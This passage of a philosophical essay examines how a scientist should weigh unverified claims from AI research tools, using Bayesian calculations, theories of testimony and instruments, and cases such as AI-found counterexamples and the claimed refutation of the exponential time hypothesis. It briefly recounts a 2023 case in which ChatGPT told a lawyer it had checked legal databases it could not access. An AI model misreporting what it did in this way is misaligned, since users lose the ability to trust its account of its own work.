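This is greater than *r* when *h* is greater than *a*, and smaller when *h* is smaller, so trust falls when the claim's prior probability is lower than an unreliable source's chance of asserting it. The biologist's good tool makes mistakes, so her threshold is slightly different, at a prior of one-third, where the good tool would also assert the claim 30% of the time. If she had given the claim a prior of 50%, the same report would have raised her trust from 80% to 85%.

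A surprising claim can count in a tool's favor. Suppose the poor tool mostly repeated the consensus and made claims like this only 2% of the time. The biologist's trust would then rise to 92%, because a surprising claim would suggest that she wasn't using the poor tool. So she needs some idea of how bad tools in this field typically fail.

People seem to adjust their trust in this way. In experiments with simple messages, Collins, Hahn, von Gerber and Olsson (2018) found that participants revised their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was. Participants also gave more weight to messages from sources they thought were more reliable.

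This approach can mislead a reviewer whose prior is wrong. Suppose the tool makes three unrelated claims in the biologist's field, all of them true, and she gives each a prior of 1%. She gives the claims probabilities of 6.6%, 2.7% and 1.4% as they arrive. Her trust in the tool falls from 80% to 43%, then 13%, then 3%, although it has been right every time. Rechecking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem, because each step follows correctly from her assumptions.

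Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to compare judging a source by how well its reports fit one's existing beliefs with judging it by whether those reports turn out to be true. Only the second method would correct a bad prior in the biologist's case. Even one confirmed report would interrupt her loss of trust in the source, so she has good reason to check some of the claims she finds implausible, not only those she is inclined to accept.

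### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the likelihood ratio measures what the report adds to things the reviewer already knows. With K for her existing evidence, the ratio she needs is

P(E | H, K) / P(E | not-H, K)

Suppose the tool bases its conclusion on a dozen published papers, all of which the biologist had read before she settled on a prior of 1%. The papers lean towards a causal link, but she thinks her own experiments outweigh them. Any system given those papers would probably report a link, perhaps 90% of the time if there is one and 85% of the time if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, and the report moves her only from 1% to about 1.1%, because she had already taken the papers into account.

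A second tool's agreement adds less evidence if it tends to make the same errors as the first. If two tools each had a likelihood ratio of 16 and their errors were independent, their agreement would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to about 72%. If the second tool would always give the same answer as the first, because both summarise the same papers in the same way, the probability would stay at the roughly 14% reached after the first tool's result. Even tools from different companies wouldn't have independent errors if both relied on the same flawed study.

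A tool may also have drawn on the reviewer's own papers. If its answer then agrees with her, she has learned that it assessed her papers favorably, or merely that it found them, and she shouldn't count the agreement as independent evidence. Jäger defends a limited exception. When an authority believes something partly for a reason that another person already has, the fact that the authority found the reason convincing is separate from the reason itself, so he sees no error in that person adding it to their evidence. That seems right, but how much it adds varies. A careful specialist who could easily have rejected the biologist's experiments gives her some new support by accepting them, while a tool that repeats the conclusions of whatever it retrieves gives her almost none.

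The biologist can still weigh null results that the tool has already read. Preemptionists would make their own charge of double counting, but she can count the results once, in her prior, and then ask how often a tool that had seen them would still report a link. Suppose it would do so 60% of the time if the link were real and only 1% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 60, which raises the probability of the claim from 1% to about 38%. A report that takes her evidence into account can thus be much stronger evidence than one that overlooks it, and she can give it that extra weight without discarding anything. She does need grounds for thinking that the tool weighed the results properly, because a citation to her paper shows only that it found them.

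Lackey's earlier article *To preempt or not to preempt* takes a compatible position. It rejects both replacing one's reasons with an authority's as a general policy and always adding the authority's reasons to one's own.

### Reviewers rarely know the probabilities

The most serious objection to this view is that a reviewer doesn't have the figures it requires. She can't look up how often a tool would assert a false claim about this protein, and published accuracy rates measure something else. Her prior is also partly a guess. If she chooses the numbers after reading the report, she can get almost any answer she likes and present her first reaction as a calculation.

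The tool's stated confidence is not enough to determine how much weight its claim deserves. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a language model can express high confidence in a recommendation and then reverse it when someone rewords the question. They propose judging a recommendation by how well it holds up when a user repeats the question, changes its wording or the order of the options, adds realistic details, and finally moves to related situations. In their trials on choices between two options, independent people tended to agree more with recommendations that held up through more of these tests. The association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six.

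Agreement with people is an awkward standard for judging a tool when the reviewer's problem is that the tool disagrees with experts. A tool can also give the same wrong answer every time. Inconsistent answers are more informative, because a causal claim that disappears when the reviewer rephrases her question deserves little weight.

She could roughly estimate the false-claim rate by asking the tool about proteins that good experiments have already ruled out. If it reported a causal link for 6 out of 20, she would have reason to suspect it was the poor tool in the example. If it reported none, she still couldn't assume a rate below 5%, since a tool with a rate of nearly 14% would also report none about one time in twenty.

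The best reply to the objection is that she often doesn't need exact figures. To bring a 1% claim up to even odds, a report needs a likelihood ratio of 99. Even a tool that never missed a true claim would have to assert false ones of this kind only about 1% of the time. The biologist may have no idea whether the real rate is 4% or 20% and still be confident that it isn't as low as 1%. This comparison requires very little precision. *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (Vanderburgh, 2005), a defence of Hume against Earman, begins with Aristotle's remark that an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows.

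She can do a similar calculation with ranges. If her prior is between 0.5% and 3%, and the likelihood ratio is between 3 and 20, the posterior is between about 1.5% and 38%. Even at 38%, she shouldn't accept the claim. It's less clear whether the claim justifies an expensive experiment, because a 38% chance of a new cause of disease might be high enough and a 1.5% chance might not.

Sometimes the ranges are too wide for a reviewer to decide even whether to accept the claim. A reviewer who knew less about the protein might put her prior between 10% and 40% and the ratio between 2 and 30, so her posterior could be anywhere from 18% to 95%. If she wrote down her prior before opening the report, the tool's conclusion at least couldn't influence it. But she would have to learn more about the protein or the tool to narrow the range.

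## The view that the claim earns no credit until it is checked

A reviewer who can't estimate a tool's likelihood ratio could give its report no weight. On this view, the biologist treats "this protein causes this disease" as a hypothesis that a program generated. She leaves its probability at 1% and uses the report only as a list of things to check. She would have to do the same if the report had agreed with her.

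### Why an output is not someone's word

When a colleague tells the biologist about a result, he normally believes it, and she can hold him responsible if it turns out to be wrong. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind the common refusal to count AI outputs as testimony. A testifier must intend to convey something, be a rational person who is responsible for what they convey, and be someone whom others can trust in a way that makes betrayal possible. On the mainstream view, AI systems meet none of these conditions.

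Responsibility matters most to a reviewer. The philosopher Richard Moran, whom Goldberg quotes, holds that a speaker who asserts something guarantees its truth, and that this guarantee gives her words their value as testimony. A scientist who vouches for a false result can damage her career, whereas a program has nothing to lose, and people will blame its programmers or its user instead.

A tool's prose is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, notes that people who can write like physicists usually know some physics, because they pick up the language while learning the subject. The same inference doesn't hold for language models. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research showing that users may still take fluent, confident wording as a sign of credibility. Some philosophers call AI output "bullshit",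 which the University of Kent's *Learning from AI’s Bullshit* explains is Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without concern for the truth.

Magnus also doubts that a reader can rely on a chatbot's track record, because its accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and companies keep changing the models. Testing it on familiar questions may not help either. A human expert who answers those correctly probably knows more than the tester can check, since it would be a coincidence if his knowledge ended exactly where the tester's did. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could give pretty good answers about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and terrible ones about a related thesis that only a handful of papers name. A tool that does well on famous proteins could similarly fail on an obscure one.

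Some of this is dated, because Magnus's examples come from 2023, when a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real and it replied that it had checked legal databases it could not access. Current research tools do retrieve papers and run code, and a reviewer can inspect both, but the tools' prose still sounds expert when they are wrong.

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that none of the main theories of testimony justifies a belief based only on a language model's say-so, although a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions. But an output can deserve belief without being testimony. Freiman reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway station announcements "fake testimony". Fricker still accepts that a passenger who learns that a machine produced the announcement can go on believing it.

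The missing guarantee matters because it affects how often a source makes false claims. In the earlier example, a tool that reported 80% of real causal links and 5% of false ones raised the claim's probability from 1% to about 14%. A colleague who fears embarrassment might report real links just as often but false ones only 1% of the time, which would raise it to about 45%. That is a good reason to give the tool less credit than the colleague, but it would deserve no credit only if it reported false links as often as real ones.

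### Readings from an instrument

People form justified beliefs about the temperature by reading a thermometer, even though a reading isn't testimony. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, describes the philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of such beliefs. On this account, the instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user needs some non-arbitrary ground for assuming that it is, such as its past results or what other people have told her. A biologist who knew nothing about her tool's performance would lack that ground.

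Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so Sosa's account would leave almost nobody justified. Iizuka replies that a person who glances at a clock believes only that it is roughly five to two. He also thinks Sosa is wrong to require accuracy, since someone who sets her clock ten minutes fast can still tell the time from it. She needs the clock to be stable, meaning its output bears a constant relation to the world, and she needs a reliable way to interpret it.

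Iizuka extends this to conversational AI. When ChatGPT translated philosophy into Japanese, it often rendered the technical term "defeat" with a word for losing a fight. A user who knows this can substitute the right term and keep the rest of the translation. She is treating the system as an instrument, whereas a user who takes the output at face value treats it as a testifier. Chatbots are better suited than people to being treated as instruments, because users can repeat a question with slight variations and tell one another about the quirks they find.

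A reviewer could read research tools this way too. Suppose the biologist knows that her tool tends to write "causes" when its analysis shows only an association. She can take the report as a sign that the public dataset contains an association, and barely change her view of the causal claim. She then learns something from an unchecked report without believing its causal claim. This works only if the tool's errors follow a pattern. Iizuka's contrasting example is a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast, from which nobody can learn anything.

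Freiman doubts that theories of instruments fit conversational AI, because those theories deal with signs and indicators, whereas an AI system produces sentences. He has proposed a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", to account for both the non-human source and the linguistic content. Iizuka objects that Freiman has only sketched this category and hasn't worked out when such beliefs would be justified, which is what a reviewer needs to know.

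The comparison with instruments supports the no-credit view less than it seems to. People don't confirm every reading from a thermometer they have tested. If an AI tool's claims are like readings, a reviewer should withhold credit from an untested tool's claims, but she has no reason to withhold it from the claims of a tool whose errors she understands.

### Hypothesis or evidence

Khosrowi and Finn, in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, ask whether AI outputs can be evidence or only hypotheses that need evidence. Archaeologists have begun using generative AI to reconstruct broken pottery. Khosrowi and Finn imagine a system called AlphaPot, which accurately restores test pots whose original shape researchers already know. The researchers then give it a pot with missing pieces. If the reconstruction is only a hypothesis, they have a reason to look for evidence that the pot had that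 shape. If it is evidence, they can already use it to argue about where the pot came from and who traded it.

Sceptics about computer simulation say that a program only works out the consequences of what people put into it. Khosrowi and Finn answer with the philosopher Wendy Parker's proposal that a simulation can be evidence that other evidence exists. This helps someone who can't access the other evidence or doesn't know how to interpret it. Parker calls it higher-order evidence, but in a different sense from the one used so far. Khosrowi and Finn also suggest, more boldly, that a generative system may find patterns that experts can't extract from the same data, in which case its output would be new evidence even for those experts.

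Parker's proposal suits the genetic half of the biologist's report. The biologist has never worked with the dataset, so the report gives her some reason to think that it contains evidence of a link. If she has already read the dozen papers, the half that covers them gives her almost no new information.

Khosrowi and Finn restrict their argument to the historical sciences, and they warn of a real risk of "low-cost bogus AI-driven science". Researchers also tested AlphaPot on pots whose shape they knew, an advantage the biologist's tool may lack.

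### The case for crediting unchecked output

Lackey's theory of testimony removes one obstacle to giving a tool credit. As Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* explains, the dominant view is that a hearer learns from a speaker's belief, which the words merely express. Lackey holds that the hearer learns from the statement itself. In her example, a teacher who privately rejects evolution teaches it accurately, and her pupils gain knowledge that she doesn't have. Zimmerman (2008), in *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, thinks she shows that people can learn from speakers who don't believe what they say, provided the statements are reliable.

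If the teacher's disbelief doesn't matter, it is hard to see why a program's lack of belief should. Lackey doesn't draw this conclusion. Freiman notes that part of Lackey's definition covers any communication that a hearer reasonably takes as conveying information, which could include a chatbot's, but that Lackey also says testimonial beliefs come from persons. Even if Lackey's view extends to tools, it doesn't entitle the biologist to believe the report, because she still has to find out whether the tool's statements are reliable.

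Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people already treat factual AI output as testimony. People argue with chatbots, accept corrections from them and get frustrated by evasive answers, which nobody does with a thermometer. Petruzella admits that these observations fall short of formal social science, and uses them mainly to criticise how people dismiss AI statements about inner states. These habits don't show that people are right to trust factual output. But Petruzella argues that someone who relies on AI output in one area needs a principled reason for dismissing it in another. By the same reasoning, a reviewer can ask for more support for a claim she finds improbable, but she can't reasonably count a tool's unchecked reports as evidence only when she agrees with them.

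Bell proposes that philosophers reason about AI systems as if they were testifiers, without claiming that they are. He adapts Mary Hesse's account of scientific analogies. On this account, a comparison supports a conclusion if the shared features are the ones that matter and no known difference interferes. For example, a layperson choosing between two experts should look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree. AI systems have counterparts of all these, so the same advice applies. Bell lists sincerity and vulnerability to the consequences of a mistake among the differences, but thinks they don't affect this choice.

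Bell's analogy seems right when someone has measured the tool's record on the kind of claim at issue. Without a measured record, the biologist can still judge a colleague's reliability partly by his sincerity and his fear of being wrong. She has no such evidence about the tool, so the analogy is weakest for the sort of report she has received.

### The rule applied to a tool with a known error rate

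Suppose extensive tests have shown that a tool reports 80% of true causal claims and 5% of false ones. If a reviewer gives a claim a prior of 50% and the tool then reports it, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 94%. Under a strict no-credit rule she would stay at 50%, even though she would take into account the result of a medical test with the same error rates.

With a prior of 1%, the same report raises the probability to only 14%. She should reject the claim with or without the rule, so the rule does no harm until she runs a check. If the claim passes a check that true claims are nine times as likely to pass as false ones, the probability rises from 14% to 59%. If she had ignored the report, it would rise from 1% to only 8%.

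A defender could say that the report gets its credit back once the claim passes the check, so the reviewer would also reach 59%. But in that case the report was evidence from the start, and she probably relied on it when she decided what to check. If it hadn't changed the probability, she would have had no more reason to test this protein than any equally interesting one that the tool hadn't mentioned.

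A weaker rule avoids these objections. The reviewer lets the report change her probability, but she doesn't accept the claim or build on it until something else supports it. When the claim is surprising, this rarely conflicts with weighing all the evidence, because a report from this tool could bring a claim to 95% by itself only if the prior was above 54%. The rule also protects her if she has overestimated the tool.

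### What a check is worth

The earlier calculation gave the claim a 6.6% probability of being true, allowing for the biologist's uncertainty about whether her tool was good or poor. At that rate, 70 of every 1,060 such reports would be true and 990 false. Suppose she has a check that passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. It would pass 63 of the true claims and 99 of the false ones, so a claim that passes would have about a 39% probability of being true (63/162). A claim that fails would have a probability of about 0.8%.

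If a second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 57 true claims and 10 false ones would pass both, so a claim that passes both has about an 85% probability of being true. If the second check instead misses most of the same errors as the first, and passes 80% of the false claims that the first let through, about 57 true claims and 79 false ones would remain, and the probability would be only about 42%.

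| What the claim has passed | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6.6% |
| One check (passes 90% of true claims, 10% of false) | 9 | 39% |
| One check that never fails a true claim (100%, 10%) | 10 | 41% |
| One stricter check (90%, 1%) | 90 | 86% |
| Two independent checks (90%, 10% each) | 81 | 85% |
| Two checks, the second passing 80% of the first one's false passes | 10.1 | 42% |

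These figures assume that the biologist knows the pass rates, that the second check passes 90% of the true claims that passed the first, and that the rates hold for the claims this tool reports. A check that relied on the same faulty data as the tool might catch 90% of false claims in general but miss most of the tool's. If it passed 80% of the tool's false claims, a pass would raise the probability that the claim is true from 6.6% to only about 7.4%. Magnus similarly argues that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the user little better off than asking once.

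Iizuka uses the same arithmetic to show how an unreliable source can be useful. If 60% of a chatbot's statements are true, and a user correctly sorts true statements from false ones 90% of the time, about 93% of the statements she believes will be true. Her filter is as good as the biologist's first check, but the results differ because the biologist starts at 6.6% rather than 60%. If the biologist started from 57.9%, the accuracy that experts found for Kosmos's statements combining data with literature, she would also arrive at about 93% and be far too confident about a claim this surprising.

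Iizuka doesn't claim that real users filter this well. They may miss the signs of a false AI statement, especially if they unconsciously treat the system as a person. A formal check avoids some of this difficulty, but someone still has to measure how many false claims it lets through.

### Which checks repay their cost

The table shows the value of checks that false claims seldom pass. Cutting the false passes from 10% to 1% raises the result from 39% to 86%, while never failing a true claim raises it only to 41%. Confirming that the cited papers exist is quick, but a false claim can easily cite real papers. Karnatak and colleagues set a more demanding standard, under which citations are not enough unless the user can tell whether a source supports the specific claim.

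How much checking a claim deserves depends on how much would be lost by accepting it if it were false and by rejecting it if it were true. Suppose accepting the causal claim would gain the biologist 100 weeks of useful work if it were true and waste 300 weeks if it were false. She should then accept it only if the probability that it is true is above 75%. A claim that starts at 6.6% can't reach that threshold by passing one check, but it can by passing two independent checks, so the first is worth running only if she is prepared to run the second. Accepting only the claims that pass both would gain her an average of about 2.5 weeks per report, before subtracting the time the checks take.

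Whether that is worth the time depends on the order of the checks. Suppose one takes a day and the other is a six-week experiment. If she starts with the short one, she needs the experiment for only about 15% of reports, and checking takes about 1.1 weeks on average. If she starts with the experiment, checking takes about six weeks on average, and she would do better to reject the report unchecked. If the two checks shared their errors as in the last row of the table, running both would be a waste, because even a claim that passed both would stay well below 75%.

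With the same stakes, checking is more worthwhile when the claim is less surprising. If the biologist had given the claim a prior of 50%, the report would have raised it to 87.5%, high enough for her to accept it without checking. One check would still gain her an average of 25 weeks, because a failed check would lower the probability to about 44% and stop her from accepting the claim.

A surprising claim may be worth more if it is true. If accepting a true one gained her 1,000 weeks, she would need only a 23% probability that it was true, and a single check would be enough. If she were deciding whether to start a clinical trial, accepting a false claim might do 19 times as much harm as accepting a true one would do good. She would then need a probability of 95%, and two independent checks would not be enough. A third check of the same quality would raise the probability to about 98%, provided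 its errors were independent of those in the first two.

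## When an expert's own evidence defeats the claim, and what can reverse that

The biologist may feel that she doesn't need any checks, because her own tests found no sign that the protein matters. She concludes that the report is wrong, even if she can't find the error. Experts routinely reject claims this way, and they are often right. Philosophers call someone steadfast if she keeps her view when a capable source disagrees.

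### The case for holding one's ground

Thomas Kelly defended a strong form of steadfastness in 2005, before he adopted the total evidence view. Suppose two people share the same evidence, but only one of them draws the conclusion it supports. Kelly argued that this person may keep her belief, because the other person's mistake doesn't change what the evidence supports. Philosophers now call this the right reasons view. It explains why two people who disagree needn't be equally justified just because they feel equally sure. If the biologist's experiments do show that the protein has no effect, a tool's failure to reach that conclusion is an error in the tool.

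But someone who has misread her evidence will apply the same reasoning with the same confidence. Aisha, the pilot short of oxygen, may have calculated her fuel correctly, but she would be foolish to rely on the calculation. The right reasons view may correctly describe who is justified, but it doesn't help the biologist find out whether she is justified.

The philosopher David Christensen defends a principle called Independence. When someone disagrees with me about a claim, I should judge how far to trust him without relying on my own reasoning about that claim. Otherwise I could dismiss any critic as unreliable just because he believes something I think is false. A biologist could dismiss even an excellent AI tool this way, by deciding that it must be bad at genetics because it generated a claim she thinks is false, such as that a certain protein causes a disease.

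Independence still lets people dismiss some disagreements. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. If one gets $43 and the other $45, both should become much less confident. But if one gets $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can ignore that answer.

Adam Elga's account of disagreement, also from 2007, explains the difference. Elga generally thinks that people should give an equal's opinion as much weight as their own. But he makes this depend on whom each person would have expected to be right, before working through the question, if they disagreed in this particular way. Before doing any arithmetic, anyone would say that a share larger than the bill must be a slip or a joke, so dismissing it doesn't depend on the disputed calculation.

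Few AI-generated reports are that absurd. If the report said that humans don't produce the protein at all, the biologist could reject that claim immediately because she has measured the protein in volunteers. She can't dismiss a causal claim as readily for conflicting with some null results, because she knew before reading the report that null results are sometimes misleading.

Elga's question also helps with a problem in the earlier calculations. The biologist trusted the tool less because it made a claim she considered only 1% likely. Independence might seem to rule out using that 1%, since it comes from the reasoning in dispute. She can address this by asking how often claims she rated at 1% have turned out to be true. If about one in a hundred did, she can keep her figures. If one in ten did, she should start from 10%, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 16 would raise her probability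 to 64% instead of 14%. Few scientists keep such a record, though.

Critics of Independence point out that it can leave people with no basis for judging how reliable someone who disagrees with them is. Elga describes two people who disagree about abortion and almost every moral question connected with it. Once they set those questions aside, neither has much left to judge the other by. The biologist, by contrast, can set aside her views on this protein and still know how careful her laboratory is and how the tool has performed on other claims.

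Her best argument for rejecting the report is that she has evidence the tool lacked. Kelly, Christensen and Elga are mainly concerned with people who have the same evidence, whereas the tool had no access to her lab books. She can grant that it reasoned perfectly from its papers and dataset and still reject its conclusion. I think this is a reviewer's strongest form of steadfastness, and it is consistent with Independence.

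### The dogmatism paradox

Even well-founded confidence has to respond to new evidence. Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about this in the early 1970s, and Gilbert Harman published it in his 1973 book *Thought*. Suppose the biologist knows that the protein doesn't cause the disease. Then any evidence that it does is misleading, and she ought to disregard evidence she knows to be misleading. So she can decide today to disregard all future evidence of a link, however good it is.

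Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would allow anyone who knows something to ignore all evidence against it. Harman's answer is that new evidence can make someone lose knowledge. The biologist may know on Monday that there is no link. If a careful experiment finds one on Tuesday, she no longer knows this, even if the experiment later turns out to be a fluke. Her plan to ignore the experiment depended on knowledge she has now lost.

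The paradox also looks less convincing with numbers. Suppose she is 99% sure there is no link, and the experiment would report a link 90% of the time if there were one and 0.3% of the time if there weren't. In 10,000 such cases, the experiment would report a link in 90 of the 100 where one exists and in about 30 of the 9,900 where none does.

On Monday, she can be about 99% sure that the experiment won't correctly report a link, because it does so in only 90 of the 10,000 cases. This is mostly because the experiment is unlikely to report any link. When it does report one, it is right in 90 of 120 cases, or 75%. Her confidence on Monday that she wouldn't see good evidence of a link is no reason to dismiss that evidence once she has seen it.

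The expert still doesn't have to read every report that contradicts her, since her time is limited and most reports of this kind may not be worth it. But if she hasn't looked at a report, she can't count its failure to persuade her as further support for her view.

### When the expert's own evidence is good enough

How far the biologist can rely on her experiments depends first on how directly they test the claim. Removing the protein from mice tests whether it contributes to the disease, but only in mice. Her patient measurements show only that patients and healthy volunteers had similar levels at the time. The protein could have done its damage years earlier and then returned to normal levels. Neither experiment tests exactly what the report asserts, but together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

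She should also ask whether her results are independent of each other. If she used the same antibody to confirm that the protein was missing from the mice and to measure it in patients, and that antibody binds to a different protein, this one fault could explain both null results. Three years of work would then count for little more than a single experiment. Her experiments must also be independent of the report, because a fault in a shared source could affect both.

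The question reviewers most often skip is whether the experiment would probably have shown the effect if it were real. Suppose a reviewer gave the causal claim a 20% probability before doing any experiments, and each experiment had a 5% chance of showing an effect when there was none. The table shows how far null results would lower that probability.

| Chance that each experiment detects a real effect | Probability of the claim after one null result | After two independent null results |
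|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 30% | 16% | 12% |

Two sensitive experiments that find no link practically rule out the claim, while two insensitive ones leave it with a 12% chance of being true. A scientist who ran the insensitive experiments could truthfully say that she looked twice and found nothing, but she would be wrong to treat a report of a link as already refuted.

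It also matters whether the tool already had her results, because a report that properly accounts for them is harder to reject than one that omits them. She can often find out by searching the report's citations and reading its discussion of her papers.

A reviewer who has simply never heard of a proposed mechanism has none of this evidence. She might be surprised because she knows thoroughly what other people have ruled out, or just because there is a gap in her reading. Similarly, a consensus deserves a lot of weight if it summarises hundreds of careful tests, but it can also persist because nobody has seriously tried to overturn it.

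An OpenAI model recently disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which makes the reputation partly self-fulfilling. In such cases, the lack of a counterexample is weaker evidence than it appears, because few people were looking for one.

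### What cancels each reason for doubt

If the biologist rejects the report because of her null results, two things can change her mind. One is new evidence that the protein causes the disease. The other is an explanation of why her experiments would have missed a real effect. For example, her mice might have made a closely related protein in place of the missing one.

She needs some reason to believe the explanation for why her experiment missed the effect, because anyone can invent one. In this case she could measure the related protein, which may have acted as a substitute, in stored tissue. Suppose she had given the claim a 20% chance of being true, and a null result from a sensitive experiment had lowered that to 2.6%. If she then learned that the substitute protein would have hidden a real effect 80% of the time, she should raise her estimate to about 17%. Explaining away the null result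 can't raise it above 20%, so she would still need evidence for the claim before accepting it.

Doubts about the tool, by contrast, require a check of this output that doesn't rely on the tool. If she suspects that the tool matched patients to the wrong measurements, for instance, someone could write new code for the matching step. A good track record isn't enough, because a tool that is usually right could still have made this mistake. A new mouse experiment wouldn't show whether the code was correct either, although a strong enough result might mean that she no longer needed to know.

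Many people instead ask the model whether it is sure. Suppose its first report raised the claim's probability from 1% to 14%, and that it would repeat its conclusion 97% of the time if the claim were true and 94% of the time if it were false. Hearing the conclusion again would raise the probability only from 14% to 14.3%. If the model withdrew it, the probability would fall to about 7.5%. Asking again can therefore give the expert a reason to drop the claim, but almost no reason to accept it.

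Greater confidence from the model doesn't help either, unless she knows that it is more often right when it sounds more confident. Even then, its confidence is only evidence about how reliable the first report was. It can't explain her null results, because it isn't a new observation of the protein, and a model that misread a column of data may still sound confident. She should treat a new argument or citation differently, because she can check it herself. For example, if the model replies that her antibody also binds to another protein, she can test that in the laboratory.

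In mathematics, a single check can sometimes remove both kinds of doubt. The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test at every point, another polynomial map can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to find a counterexample in July 2026, and that several independent mathematicians have verified it. A mathematician could check the counterexample by confirming that the map passes the test and sends two different points to the same place. She wouldn't need to trust Claude, and decades of belief in the conjecture would give her no reason to doubt the result.

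### The exponential time hypothesis before October 2026

Most proofs are much harder to check than that. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which hundreds of computer science papers rely on.

The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3SAT. The input is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and each condition involves at most three variables. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all quickly becomes hopeless. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, state their hypothesis as follows:

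There is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3SAT with *n* variables in O(2^(εn)) time.

An algorithm that takes 2^(n/2) steps is much faster than trying every assignment, but it is consistent with ETH. Refuting ETH requires showing that the exponent can eventually fall below every fixed fraction of *n*.

Nobody had proved ETH, so experts' confidence in it had to come from elsewhere. Part of it came from a long, failed search for an algorithm that runs in less than exponential time. Williams's talk *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* lists the best worst-case algorithms then known. For the version of the problem with *k* variables per condition, the running time was roughly 2^(n − n/k), which still grows exponentially. According to the abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, ETH and a stronger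 version also give a unified picture of how hard many problems are. The abstract adds that this would be true even if both were false, so their usefulness is a reason to study ETH more than a reason to believe it.

Researchers in this field are used to believing things they can't prove. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argues that science can suffer from too much scepticism. He agrees with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that another science would by now have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Barak and Aaronson may be right, but ETH is a considerably stronger conjecture. 3SAT could be very hard without being as hard as ETH requires, so not all evidence for P ≠ NP is evidence for ETH.

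Most of the hundreds of papers that assumed ETH asked what would follow if it were true. They might have led to a contradiction and didn't, which is some evidence for ETH, but less than hundreds of tests would provide.

Ryan Williams of MIT was less convinced of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) than most of his colleagues. In a 2018 paper that put rough probabilities on open problems, he gave P = NP a 20% chance. If P = NP, then 3SAT has a fast algorithm and ETH is false, so he can't consistently have given ETH more than 80%. In an AFP interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he called himself "a prominent skeptic" of the hypothesis and said he felt vindicated.

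A difference like this matters a great deal before anyone has checked a proof. Suppose two specialists agree that a company's announcement has a likelihood ratio of 16. One who had given ETH a 1% chance of being false should raise that to 14%, while one who had started at 20% should raise it to 80%.

### The claimed refutation and its review

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and Lean verified it the next day. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that within hours, Anthropic said its model had reached a nearly identical proof, also on 16 October. Impagliazzo said it was a complete shock that everything had happened on the same day.

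The companies' word alone justified interest and some caution, because about a year earlier OpenAI researchers had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems when it had only found existing solutions (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The two models' agreement was stronger evidence than either claim alone, but if one proof had a gap, the other would probably have it too, because the proofs were nearly identical.

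The Lean verification was much better evidence. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write out a theorem and its proof. A small program then checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if a step is missing. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were. The verification therefore checked this particular output without relying on the tool that produced it, and because the output was a proof, passing the check was also new evidence about ETH itself.

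According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version confirms a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper does, but one still strong enough to refute ETH. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false, but not for someone who wants to use the paper's exact bound.

Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Williams, who doubted it, agreed to help organise an independent review. They were a sensible combination because they had started from different views and all understood the problem very well. They wrote that their participation should not count as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. According to Enter.co, the company agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference.

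Some academics objected that OpenAI had picked its own reviewers. Geekweek says a team of three spent ten days making the proof more readable before the company released it, but even then nobody had fully analysed the material. Paturi told AFP that "a company's announcement cannot substitute for the community's assessment." At the end of October, NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* still reported that researchers had not independently verified the proofs.

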